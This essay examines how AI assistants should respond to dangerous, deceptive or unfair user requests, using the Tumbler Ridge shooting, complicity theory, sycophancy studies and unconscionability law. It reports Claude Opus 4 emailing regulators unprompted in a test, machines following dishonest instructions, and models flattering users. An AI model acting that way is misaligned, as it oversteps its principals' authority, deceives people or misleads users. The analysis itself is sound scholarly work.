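On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and a teaching assistant at a school, and then killed herself.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that an automated system flagged her conversations as possible warnings of violence and that employees then read them. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's rule was to refer users who posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had found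 no credible or imminent planning. She evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

OpenAI told the Canadian government later in February that it had relaxed its threshold "several months ago", and that it would have reported her under the new rules. The company explained that a user may be dangerous even without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

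Later lawsuits dispute OpenAI's account of its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company in California for failing to warn the police.

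*Tarasoff* may not help these plaintiffs much. OpenAI is not its users' therapist, and the ruling on the campus police suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough to create a duty. The plaintiffs can reply that people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and that trained staff had reviewed this user's conversations. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that ChatGPT had encouraged her, because OpenAI would then have helped create the danger.

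The old threshold seems too strict, since a person can plan a massacre without telling a chatbot the date. But warning signs are easier to recognise after a shooting. A report also might not have saved anyone, because the police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health calls.

### How many alerts would be false

The best argument against reporting every alarming conversation is that real threats are very rare. Suppose a service has one million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users will flag nine real threats and about 1,000 harmless people. Fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real.

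Clark cited an estimate that psychiatrists locked up as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would have become violent. A detector that wrongly flags only about one in 1,000 harmless people sounds very accurate, but if it screens a million people and catches nine real threats, it flags about 111 harmless people for each threat. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only nine people in the million.

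Human reviewers could reduce false reports. The table shows two possible results, again with invented figures. Strict reviewers miss one of the nine real threats and clear 98% of the harmless users. Lenient reviewers report all nine but clear only 90% of the harmless users.

| | Real threats | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 1,000 |
| Reported by strict reviewers | 8 | 20 |
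| Reported by lenient reviewers | 9 | 100 |

Relaxing the threshold catches one more attacker but also means reporting 80 more harmless people to the police. That could be worthwhile if the police make a few discreet enquiries, but much less so if they send armed officers to a teenager's house at night. A service with 500 million users and the same rates would send the police 14,000 reports under the strict threshold and 54,500 under the relaxed one.

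### Choosing a response

This calculation is a much weaker argument against responses that do little harm when the alert is false. An assistant can tell a user that his message sounds like a plan to hurt someone, refuse to help with it, and ask what is going on. A user who is writing a novel will explain that and perhaps be slightly annoyed. But a real attacker learns to be more careful, or opens another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

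Urging the user to get help also has few drawbacks. The assistant can suggest calling a crisis line, seeing a doctor or giving his gun to a friend for a few weeks. This may work for a man frightened by his own thoughts, but it probably won't stop someone who has already decided to kill. It is often the best response when the user is a danger only to himself, though the families suing over chatbots and suicide argue that it is sometimes not enough. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, to protect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

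If the threat to someone else still looks serious, the assistant should alert a human reviewer. The reviewer can read earlier conversations, which may show, for example, that the user is writing a crime novel. But this means a stranger reads something the user thought was private. The company should tell users in advance that this can happen, and should limit review to conversations that suggest serious danger.

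Contacting the authorities can save a life when the other responses can't, but it also does the most damage when the alert is false. The company should normally leave this decision to trained people, because an AI system may be unable to check what it has read. In a test Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model found evidence, invented by the testers, that a fictional drug company was faking trial results, and emailed US regulators on its own initiative. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, but could telephone someone to check before reporting a crime.

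An exception makes sense when someone may die before a reviewer can respond and a false alarm would do little harm. The agent watching the doorbell camera should alert its principal at once and, if he doesn't answer, call an ambulance. If the neighbour has only sat down to tie her shoe, the worst likely result is a wasted trip.

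## Helping users commit lawful wrongs

Colin is having an affair. He asks an AI assistant to make up an account of a conference dinner in Denver, with enough detail about the speakers to satisfy his wife. If the assistant does, it will have written the lie he tells her.

The law on accomplices gives the assistant no reason to refuse to help with a lawful wrong. US federal law punishes people who help someone commit a crime, and tort law in many states lets a victim sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to the person who injured her. A lawful wrong is neither a crime nor a tort, so neither rule applies to helping with one.

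### What makes a helper complicit

Moral complicity has no such limit. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define it as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must at least potentially help cause the wrong, and the helper must know what he is contributing to or be at fault for not knowing. He doesn't have to want the wrong to happen.

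Their 2013 book includes a formula for how much blame a helper deserves, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Responsibility* depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew what he was doing, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero. *Badness* is how bad the wrong is. *Contribution* covers how much the help mattered and how close it was to the wrong. *Shared purpose* is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

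On an invented scale from 0 to 1, suppose Colin's lie has a badness of 0.5 and the assistant's contribution is 0.8. If the assistant understands the request but has no wish to deceive Colin's wife, it scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A friend who wrote the same story because he wanted the marriage to fail would score higher. If Colin had only asked for restaurants near the Denver convention centre, the assistant would have known nothing about the lie and would score zero. The company that decides how the assistant responds can certainly deserve blame, though people dispute whether an AI system can.

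The formula shouldn't be taken too literally, because as written, sharing the purpose of a petty lie adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a murder. Complicity can also be the right choice. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, recounts that a young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer may have made her complicit, but refusing to answer would probably have left his victims worse off.

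The assistant's best excuse is that Colin could easily use another assistant instead. Lepora and Goodin count this as part of how much the help contributes to the wrong. Help is *essential* if the wrong needed it in every similar situation, and *potentially essential* if the wrong needed it in only some of them. A second assassin who waits in case the first one misses is potentially essential. The assistant's help is at most potentially essential, which reduces the blame but does not remove it. Lawson (2013) goes further and argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame even if their part made no difference. The excuse is weak in any case, because every AI company could use it, and if they all did, no assistant would ever refuse.

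### Four requests

A law-bound assistant would write Colin's story in most US states, though it might refuse in the few that still have adultery laws, which prosecutors hardly ever use. The lie wrongs his wife, who may rely on it when deciding whether to stay married or have unprotected sex. But an assistant could reasonably write the same story for a woman whose husband is violent and who is spending the evening with a divorce lawyer. If Colin had the assistant answer his wife's texts itself, Lepora and Goodin would call it a *co-principal*, not just a helper, because its own acts would be part of the wrong.

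Nora wants her brothers, Ben and Felix, to fall out before the three of them vote on selling their late father's cabin. She asks an AI assistant to write messages to each brother repeating true but unkind things the other once said. Starting a family quarrel with true statements is not normally a tort in the United States, so an assistant bound only by law writes them. Writing them seems clearly wrong, because their only purpose is to ruin a relationship. But if Felix were secretly keeping Ben's share of the cabin's rent, Nora would have a good reason to tell Ben, and the assistant could help her do so plainly. If she never explained why she wanted the messages, the assistant might not know enough to be complicit.

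A man wants his 82-year-old mother to leave him her house and leave his sister nothing. Courts can set aside a will made under undue influence, so an assistant bound only by law would tell him not to hurry her and to let her see her own lawyer, which gives her some protection. But it would also write messages for him to send her every Sunday, until she gave in, about the career he gave up to live near her. Whether he is acting wrongly depends mainly on whether he is giving her reasons or wearing her down. If he nursed her for nine years without pay, he can fairly say so in one letter and ask her to consider it, and an assistant could help him write it.

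A student in New York asks for an essay on *Macbeth* to hand in as her own, which her school forbids. She would break no law, but her helper might. New York prohibits selling essays that the seller has reason to believe a student will submit, and England has had a similar law since 2022. An assistant bound only by law would have to consider such laws if it charged for its work, but a free one in a state without them would write the essay. This is the least serious of the four wrongs, though it is unfair to classmates who did the work. The request would be fine if her teacher allowed AI or if she wanted a sample to study. Most people who ask for an essay on *Macbeth* don't say why, and an assistant shouldn't assume they are cheating.

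### The defence from a lawyer's role

Some professionals may help with things they think are wrong. For example, a lawyer may draw up a will for a client who is disinheriting her children because they are anti-war activists. According to Wendel's *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers*, most American lawyers would sum up their role as "zealous advocacy within the bounds of the law". That phrase comes from a 1969 code and is no longer in the enforceable rules, but it is also a fair description of a law-bound assistant.

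In 1976, the legal philosopher Charles Fried asked whether a good lawyer can be a good person, and Wu (2025) takes up the question again in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers*. Fried assumed that the lawyer scrupulously follows the profession's rules. He thought such a life deserves respect because a lawyer is like a friend, and people may put their friends' interests ahead of strangers'. Critics replied that clients pay for this friendship and owe the lawyer no loyalty in return.

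Stephen Pepper's defence, as *The Role of Attorney Conscience* describes it, relies on democracy instead. Legislatures and courts answer to the public in a way that lawyers do not, so a lawyer who refuses lawful work on moral grounds puts her private judgement above theirs and denies her client access to the law. Bradley Wendel similarly argues that people disagree deeply about morality, and that law gives them terms for living together. David Luban's *Misplaced Fidelity*, a review of Wendel's book, finds this argument too complacent about American law.

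Richard Wasserstrom criticised the standard view of the lawyer's role in 1975. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his article, *Session 25*, quote his description of the lawyer as an "amoral technician". He accepted this role for criminal defence, where the client may lose his liberty and the state has vast resources, but doubted that the same reasons applied to wills or tax advice. Luban, in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, also gives conscience priority over the professional role. He too makes an exception for criminal defence, but William Simon, in *Reply*, considers that exception a mistake.

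Wu answers Wasserstrom with the moral theory of W. D. Ross. Ross thought people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that none always comes first. Wu concludes that the standard role does not separate lawyers from ordinary morality. But if loyalty to a client is only one duty among several, it can't justify ignoring the rest.

Even if the defence works for lawyers, it applies poorly to Colin's assistant. AskPhilosophers compares lawyers to footballers, who produce a good match by trying to win rather than by trying to make it exciting. Arguing for one side in court can likewise produce a fair result, because the other side ideally has a lawyer too. The defence is harder to make when the people harmed are innocent third parties. Colin's wife has nobody arguing her side, and she doesn't know there is a dispute.

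Pepper's argument about access to the law doesn't help Colin much either. The law gives people the power to make a will, and a lawyer who won't draft one may keep her client from using that power. The law merely permits Colin to lie about dinner, and he can do that without an assistant. Lawyers also aren't bound only by law. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer raise moral considerations when giving advice, and withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant.

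The defence is much more convincing when a user is dealing with a court or a government agency. If a tenant has a valid defence against eviction, an assistant should help him use it even if he sounds like a terrible neighbour. The landlord can hire a lawyer, and a judge will hear both sides.

### Delegating dishonesty

A person who wants someone else to cheat for him has usually had to ask another human being, who may refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what changes when he can ask a machine, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, people watched a die roll and reported the number, and higher numbers earned them more money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the results:

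| How participants reported the number | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95% |
| They wrote rules for a machine to follow | About 75% |
| They chose the data that trained the machine | About half |
| They set a goal, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without asking for one. A son can likewise get a dishonest result by asking an assistant to "help Mum be fair about the will".

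The researchers also compared how often humans and machines followed dishonest instructions. When participants asked outright for maximum cheating in the die task, human agents complied 42% of the time and machines 93%, although the humans could earn a bonus for following instructions. In a game about reporting income for tax, humans complied 26% of the time and machines 61%. The most effective safeguard was a user prompt that specifically banned cheating, but a user who wants to cheat would not write one.

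These results weaken the excuse that the assistant is easy to replace, since a human helper would often have refused. The models were GPT-4 and others of its period, so the machine figures are weak evidence about current assistants. But the figures in the table describe what people did, which a more honest model would not necessarily change. A bigger limitation is that the experiments did not test lawful wrongs separately. Lying about income to a real tax authority is illegal, so a law-bound assistant ought to refuse it.

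Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people tended to choose agents that benefited the group, which increased cooperation. Selfishness is risky in such games because everyone can lose if the group contributes too little, whereas cheating on a die roll only earns the cheater more money. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) accepts both findings and concludes that the effect depends on the conditions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) expects dishonesty to increase as people use more AI agents, because developers design current systems to please their users. It calls for more research on how to prevent this.

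### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also contribute to a wrong by telling the user that he is right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In one example that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intentions commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

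Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who got support felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In other experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong and wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not significantly change these effects.

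*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter responding to the *Science* study, says the study establishes a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. That is a little too strong, because the researchers measured people's intentions and written messages, not what they did later. The study also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may arise because criticism made people more willing to apologise. It does show that the two kinds of advice have different effects, possibly because the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

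Companies have a commercial reason to keep giving such advice. Participants rated the supportive replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which people choose which AI acts for them, so their choices determine how common each type of AI becomes. If an assistant refuses to write Colin's alibi, he may switch to one that agrees to write it.

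### Privacy, autonomy and hearing one side

An assistant can decline to write Colin's story without invading his privacy, because he has already said what the story is for. Users can object that their families are none of an AI company's business, and they are right that an assistant should not investigate. It would be intolerable if a man had to explain his marriage before getting help with a text to his wife, and worse if the assistant warned her.

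Autonomy is a better argument for helping when the choice concerns the user's own life. If Nora wants to stop speaking to Felix, an assistant should help her write to him even if it suspects she will regret it, because she has the right to choose whom she sees. The argument is weaker for her messages to turn Ben against Felix, because she is trying to make that choice for Ben.

The assistant also hears only one side. Felix may be as selfish as Nora says, or she may have left out that she owes him money. This is a reason not to help her hurt him on her word alone, or to accuse her of lying. When a request could be innocent, the assistant should usually help, and ask a question only if the answer would change what it does. If Nora asks whether she was right to shout at Felix, the assistant can say how the argument might have looked to him and admit that it has heard only her account.

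When the purpose is clear and wrong, a short refusal with an honest alternative is better than a lecture. The assistant could offer to help Nora explain to both brothers why she wants to keep the cabin. If she writes the cruel messages herself instead, she will have to choose and send each unkind quotation, and she may stop after the first.

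## Legal standards that borrow from morality

Some laws require courts to make moral judgments. German courts must treat a contract that violates good morals as void, and US courts may refuse to enforce one that is unconscionable. Such rules are *open-ended standards*, which use evaluative words and leave courts to decide what falls under them. They are the best reply to the claim that law leaves morality out, because a wrong they cover is not lawful. The strength of that reply depends on how much the standards cover.

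### Good morals in the German Civil Code

Section 138 of the German Civil Code makes a transaction void if it violates *gute Sitten*, literally "good morals". The justice ministry's English translation uses "public policy", which hides the moral content. In particular, a deal is void if someone exploits another person's predicament, inexperience, lack of sound judgement or considerable weakness of will to get a benefit clearly out of proportion to what he gives. German courts often treat a price of about twice the market value as disproportionate.

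German courts traditionally explain good morals as the sense of decency of all people who think fairly and justly. In a case that reached the Federal Constitutional Court in 1993, a 21-year-old woman who earned little in a fish factory had guaranteed her father's bank debts up to 100,000 marks. The bank's employee had told her she was not taking on any great obligation. The court held that judges must use the Code's general clauses to correct contracts this one-sided when they result from unequal bargaining power.

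Section 826 of the German Civil Code requires anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that violates good morals to pay compensation, even if there is no contract between them. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to make Volkswagen compensate a man who had bought a used diesel car whose software cheated emissions tests, although he had no contract with Volkswagen.

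Section 826 does not require a business relationship either, so it comes closer than any US rule to covering the lie that lost Priya a friend. Her flatmate told it to end the friendship. But German law compensates non-financial loss only in limited cases, such as injury to health, so she would probably get nothing.

### Williams's stereo

*Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (Wright, 1965) gives the best-known US account of when a contract is too unfair to enforce. Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington, D.C. Under the small print, the store would spread each payment over everything she still owed money on.

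Suppose a customer owes $100 on a bed, buys a stereo for $300, and pays $40 a month. If her payments went to the oldest debt first, she would own the bed after three months. Under Williams's contract, $10 of each payment goes to the bed and $30 to the stereo, so she owns neither until she has paid for both. If she misses a payment in the ninth month, the store can take both.

In April 1962, the store sold Williams a stereo for $514.95, which raised her debt from $164 to $678. It knew that she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the contract listed the amount and her social worker's name. She soon fell behind. *The Other Walker Thomas* (Farr, 2023) reports that she had paid on time for nearly five years before that, and that a US marshal seized everything she had bought from the store.

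A local appeals court said it could not condemn the store's conduct too strongly, but it ruled for the store because it found no law that allowed it to do otherwise. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for a higher court, held that judges did have the power to refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts. He described unconscionability as having two parts:

1. One side had no meaningful choice, for example because it had very little bargaining power or because the important terms were hidden in fine print.
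2. The terms unreasonably favour the other side.

The legal scholar Arthur Leff later named these *procedural* and *substantive* unconscionability. Many US courts now require some of each, but accept less of one when there is more of the other.

Wright sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contract was unconscionable, because that court had made no findings on the question. Judge John Danaher, dissenting, thought Williams had understood her position exactly. He also warned that stores might stop giving credit to people on welfare, who may well need it, for example to buy a washing machine that could help them earn money.

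Wright borrowed his test of fairness from the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin, who asked whether terms were extreme by "the mores and business practices of the time and place". In Hart's terms, the test applies positive morality, not critical morality. If every furniture store in a city used the same harsh clause, a court that followed Corbin might find it acceptable because the clause was common.

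### How the FTC gave up "immoral" conduct

The FTC's test for unfair practices used to include an openly moral criterion. Congress left the word "unfair" undefined in 1914 because it thought any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date. In 1964, the agency said it would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court mentioned these criteria with apparent approval in 1972.

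The FTC then became much more ambitious. J. Howard Beales, who ran consumer protection at the agency in the early 2000s, describes how it tried to ban all advertising to children, partly on the ground that such advertising was immoral. Its chairman also suggested using the unfairness power against tax cheats and polluters. *The Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny", and Congress cut off its funding, closing it for several days. Beales thinks the old test let commissioners impose their personal values.

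In a December 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it would no longer treat immoral conduct as an independent ground for finding a practice unfair. It called the moral test largely redundant, since truly unethical conduct almost always also injures consumers or violates public policy. That explanation is hard to accept, because the same statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A chatbot that humiliates customers for complaining, for example, may act very badly without costing them any money.

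Congress wrote the narrower test into law in 1994. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may not call a practice unfair unless all three of these are true:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The agency may consider public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason.

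A small injury to many people can be substantial. In 1980 the pest control company Orkin raised the yearly fee on 207,000 contracts that had promised customers a fixed price for life. Each customer lost only about $7 a year, but Orkin gained more than $7.5 million. The second element often depends on how a company sells. The FTC gives the example of a firm whose workers took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. Under the third element, Beales says, high prices are not unfair in themselves, partly because they encourage other companies to enter the market.

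### Abusive and unfair practices

In 2007, Sheila Bair, who headed the federal agency that insures bank deposits, told Congress that the unfairness test could be too restrictive. She suggested adding the word "abusive" to deal with "practices that make us all uncomfortable". After the financial crisis, Congress did so for consumer financial products, such as loans and bank accounts. The CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023) explains that a company breaks this 2010 law if it materially interferes with a customer's ability to understand the terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

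- The customer doesn't understand the product's important risks, costs or conditions.
- The customer can't protect their own interests in choosing or using it.
- The customer reasonably relies on the company to act in their interests.

The first kind of abuse can be as simple as hiding a fee. In 2016, the CFPB accused a cheque-cashing company of making employees count out the money on top of the receipt so that customers couldn't see what they were charged. Unlike the FTC's unfairness test, the ban on abuse does not require proof of substantial injury.

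The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers nearly everything that businesses sell to consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls below the standard of *professional diligence* and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Professional diligence means the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a business, in line with honest market practice or good faith. If a business can foresee that a practice will mainly affect a group especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts consider its effect on an average member of that group. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. It expressly leaves questions of taste and decency to the member states.

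### An overpriced repair plan

Suppose Walter, who is 81 and easily confused, asks a washing machine company's AI agent about a strange noise. The agent offers him a three-year repair plan for $900. Other companies sell similar plans for $150, and a new machine costs $700. Twice Walter mistakes the offer for a bill he already owes. The agent corrects him each time and repeats the offer, and the third time he pays. The agent told no lies, so he would have difficulty suing for fraud.

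Walter has a good argument that the contract is unconscionable. On procedure, Wright asked whether each party had a reasonable opportunity to understand the contract, considering their education or lack of it. Walter's messages show that he did not understand it. On substance, he paid six times the usual price. In 1969, a New York court found it unconscionable to charge buyers on welfare $900, plus credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300. But the company could reply that the price was clear, that Walter could have bought a plan elsewhere, and that courts don't usually set prices.

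The FTC would look at the company's whole practice, so if the agent sells the plan to thousands of confused people, the total injury is substantial. The company would say the buyers could have avoided the injury by refusing. But the FTC recognizes that people may be unable to protect themselves when a seller exerts undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers". It says it acts on this ground only against practices that are close to coercion and cause significant harm. The high price wouldn't be unfair by itself, but selling the plan to people who think they are paying an old bill has no obvious benefit to consumers. The agency could bring a reasonable case over thousands of sales, but it would almost certainly ignore a single one.

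The ban on abusive practices would fit Walter's case best, since it covers people who can't protect their own interests. But it applies to financial products, and an ordinary repair plan is unlikely to count as one. If the company lent Walter the $900 to buy the plan, the ban could apply to the loan. His position would be stronger in Germany, because section 138 covers lack of sound judgement and the price is far more than double the market rate.

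Now suppose the plan costs $190 instead of $900. Neither US standard would likely help Walter, because a price $40 above the usual one is hardly extreme and a $40 loss is small. The agent has still wronged him by selling him the plan when it could see he didn't know what he was buying.

### What these standards leave out

Apart from section 826, these standards apply to contracts or to businesses dealing with consumers. They do not help Colin's wife, Nora's brothers or Dana, and they rarely help third parties, who have bought nothing. They also mainly cover financial harm, so many of the lies, betrayals and cruelties in earlier sections do not fall under them even when a company is involved.

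Courts also apply these standards cautiously, though less so than people often assume. Susan Randall's 2004 study of US decisions found that courts held about half of the challenged arbitration clauses unconscionable, but only about a quarter of other challenged contracts. An arbitration clause makes customers take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These rates cover only disputes that reached a judge and produced a published decision. Walter probably wouldn't sue over $900, and he may never realise he was overcharged.

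Courts usually act after the harm, too. Wright's decision came more than three years after Williams bought the stereo, and it did not settle whether she had to pay. This limit matters less for an AI agent, which can apply a standard before it makes the sale. An agent that checked whether Walter understood the contract could stop selling if he did not.

### Good morals under National Socialism

When a legal standard borrows from morality, judges can use it to enforce a terrible morality. *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, an online history of the German Civil Code, notes that the Nazis planned to replace the code with a "people's code" closer to their ideology but never did. They did not need to, because judges could reinterpret the existing code. In March 1936, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held that "good morals" in sections 138 and 826, whose wording stayed the same, took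 its content from the popular feeling that had prevailed since the Nazis came to power. The court identified that feeling with the National Socialist worldview.

The legal historian Bernd Rüthers showed in 1968 how widely German judges had reinterpreted private law in this way. His work is a serious warning about vague standards, but precise rules did not protect people either. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 forbade marriages between Jews and other Germans in precise terms.

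After the war, German courts tied good morals to the new constitution. In 1950, Erich Lüth, an official in Hamburg, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. A court ordered Lüth to stop because it found that his call violated good morals under section 826. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that order in 1958, holding that judges must interpret the section in light of basic rights, including free speech. Judges can use constitutional rights to check prevailing opinion, at least while the constitution and the courts that apply it survive.

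### Predicting the court or judging for oneself

A law-bound agent could apply an open-ended standard by predicting what a court would hold. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended something like this in 1897, when he described the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He wanted lawyers to look at the law as a bad man would, caring only about the consequences for himself. The Counselor in *Law-Following AI 1* works similarly, but assumes a dispute in which everyone knows the facts.

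Suppose, with invented numbers, that the washing machine company makes $750 if Walter's contract stands and loses $2,000 in refunds and legal costs if a court strikes it down. If the agent puts the chance of losing in court at 10%, the expected gain is 0.9 × $750 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $475, so it sells the plan. At 40%, the company can expect to lose $350, so the agent doesn't sell it. The break-even point is about 27%. Walter's confusion affects the decision only through the agent's estimate of how a judge might rule.

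The agent could instead ask whether the deal is unfair to Walter. The answer often differs from a prediction of how a court would rule. When Walker-Thomas sold Williams the stereo, Wright's court had never refused to enforce a contract as unconscionable. An agent that relied on past decisions would have expected the store to win, and it did win in the first two courts. The local appeals court condemned the sale but enforced the contract in the same opinion.

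Predictions diverge even further from morality if they also cover whether anyone will enforce the law. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2023 statement on abusive practices along with 66 other documents (Cornerstone League, *CFPB Withdraws Nearly 70 Previously Issued Guidance Documents*, 2025). NCLC (2025) points out that the agency was suspending the guidance pending review, not rejecting its content. A year later, the agency announced that it would not act where it believes consumers "simply made unwise decisions" (Mondaq, *CFPB Adopts New Enforcement Principles*). It also closed about 40% of its pending investigations (Mondaq, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Update*). Congress had not changed the ban on abuse, and state officials can still enforce it. A lender's agent that considered only the risk of federal action could now treat borrowers worse than it did in 2023, although taking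 advantage of them is just as wrong as it was then.

Philosophers of law disagree about whether a law that uses a moral term such as "unfair" makes the correct moral answer part of the law. Joseph Raz compared a moral standard to a rule that tells an English court to apply French law. Such a rule doesn't make French law part of English law. On this view, a judge who decides what counts as "unconscionable" is partly making new law. Others hold that if a statute forbids unfair contracts, a contract that really is unfair breaks the law before any judge has considered it. An agent that accepted this second view would have to make moral judgements to obey the law, but only where a moral standard applied.

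Hart raised a different objection to Holmes. A judge deciding whether a contract is unconscionable can't do it by predicting her own decision. She needs reasons, and a seller's agent could consider the same reasons before the sale.

The agent's judgement may also be wrong. It might refuse to sell a washing machine on credit to a mother on welfare, on the view that poor people shouldn't borrow. Danaher had the same worry about courts. A judge hears both sides and explains her decision, and the loser can appeal. An agent may repeat one mistake with a million customers, and few of them will learn why it turned them down.

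When deciding how to act, an agent should use the prediction to find the minimum the law requires, and then ask whether the deal is fair. In Walter's case, this means not selling him the plan, even if the company would probably win in court. Refusing any deal that fails either test would usually be sensible, but not under courts like those of 1936. If judges held that trading with Jewish merchants violated good morals, an agent following this rule would refuse to trade with them. It can avoid this only if its moral judgement can overrule the prediction in both directions, at least in extreme cases.

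Giving legal advice is different. A tenant who asks whether a harsh clause in her lease is enforceable needs to know what a court would probably decide. If the agent thinks the clause is unfair but expects the landlord to win, it should tell her both, because she could lose her home if she mistakes the agent's moral opinion for the law.

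## Whether legal permission is enough for an AI agent

Selling Walter the $190 repair plan would be legal, so the washing machine company could fairly ask why its AI agent should refuse. Voters chose the legislators who decided which sales to forbid, but not the developer that trained the agent.

### The case for law alone

This complaint can be turned into an argument with four premises:

1. People disagree about morality, and no moral theory has general acceptance.
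2. In a democracy, legislatures and courts settle these disagreements by procedures that even the losing side has reason to accept.
3. AI developers have no mandate to add moral rules of their own.
4. Legal limits are easier to predict than moral ones.

If all this is true, an agent should apparently do anything lawful that its principal asks.

Boeglin (2026) defends much of this argument, though not its conclusion, in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. He describes lawmaking as a process in which people with rival moral commitments fight over which values will bind everyone. A court has to decide a case even if philosophers still disagree about the dilemma it raises. Courts and legislatures also leave a vast written record for a model to learn from, and no moral theory has a comparable collection of authoritative decisions. Kolt and colleagues contrast this public process with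 the rules that AI companies write for their own models, often with little outside scrutiny.

Bryan Casey came closer to the conclusion in "Amoral Machines" (2017), arguing that profit-seeking companies will build robots that behave like Holmes's bad man and minimise liability rather than maximise morality. But this is mainly a prediction about what companies will do, and it doesn't show that they should. Boeglin thinks Casey went too far, partly because legal reasoning depends on values from outside the law.

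### Problems with the premises

People disagree less about most lawful wrongs than about famous moral controversies. Voters divided over abortion would mostly agree that Priya's flatmate shouldn't have lied to her. Boeglin cites Sunstein's observation that lawmakers often agree on a specific outcome without agreeing on the principle behind it. The same is true of ordinary people. A devout Catholic and an atheist can both think it is mean to sell Walter the plan.

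Democracies settle some moral disagreements by law, but not all. Legislators have debated for decades who may sell cigarettes, to whom and with what warnings, so an agent that refused to work for a tobacco company would be rejecting a compromise made by elected people. But legislators have probably never debated whether to ban lying to a flatmate about a friend. Even if they had, and had left the lie legal, the liar would be free to tell it but would have no right to anyone's help.

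Most reasons for leaving such wrongs legal, like the risk of punishing innocent people, also concern the state's use of force. An agent that declines to write the flatmate's message punishes nobody. If it has misunderstood him, he loses a few minutes and can still write to Priya himself.

AI developers have no democratic mandate, but they don't need one to refuse lawful requests, just as a printer doesn't need one to turn down a leaflet mocking a customer's ex-wife. A developer also can't avoid moral choices by following the law. If it trains its agent to write every lawful lie a user asks for, it has decided that the user's wishes matter more than the interests of the people he lies to, who gave it no mandate either.

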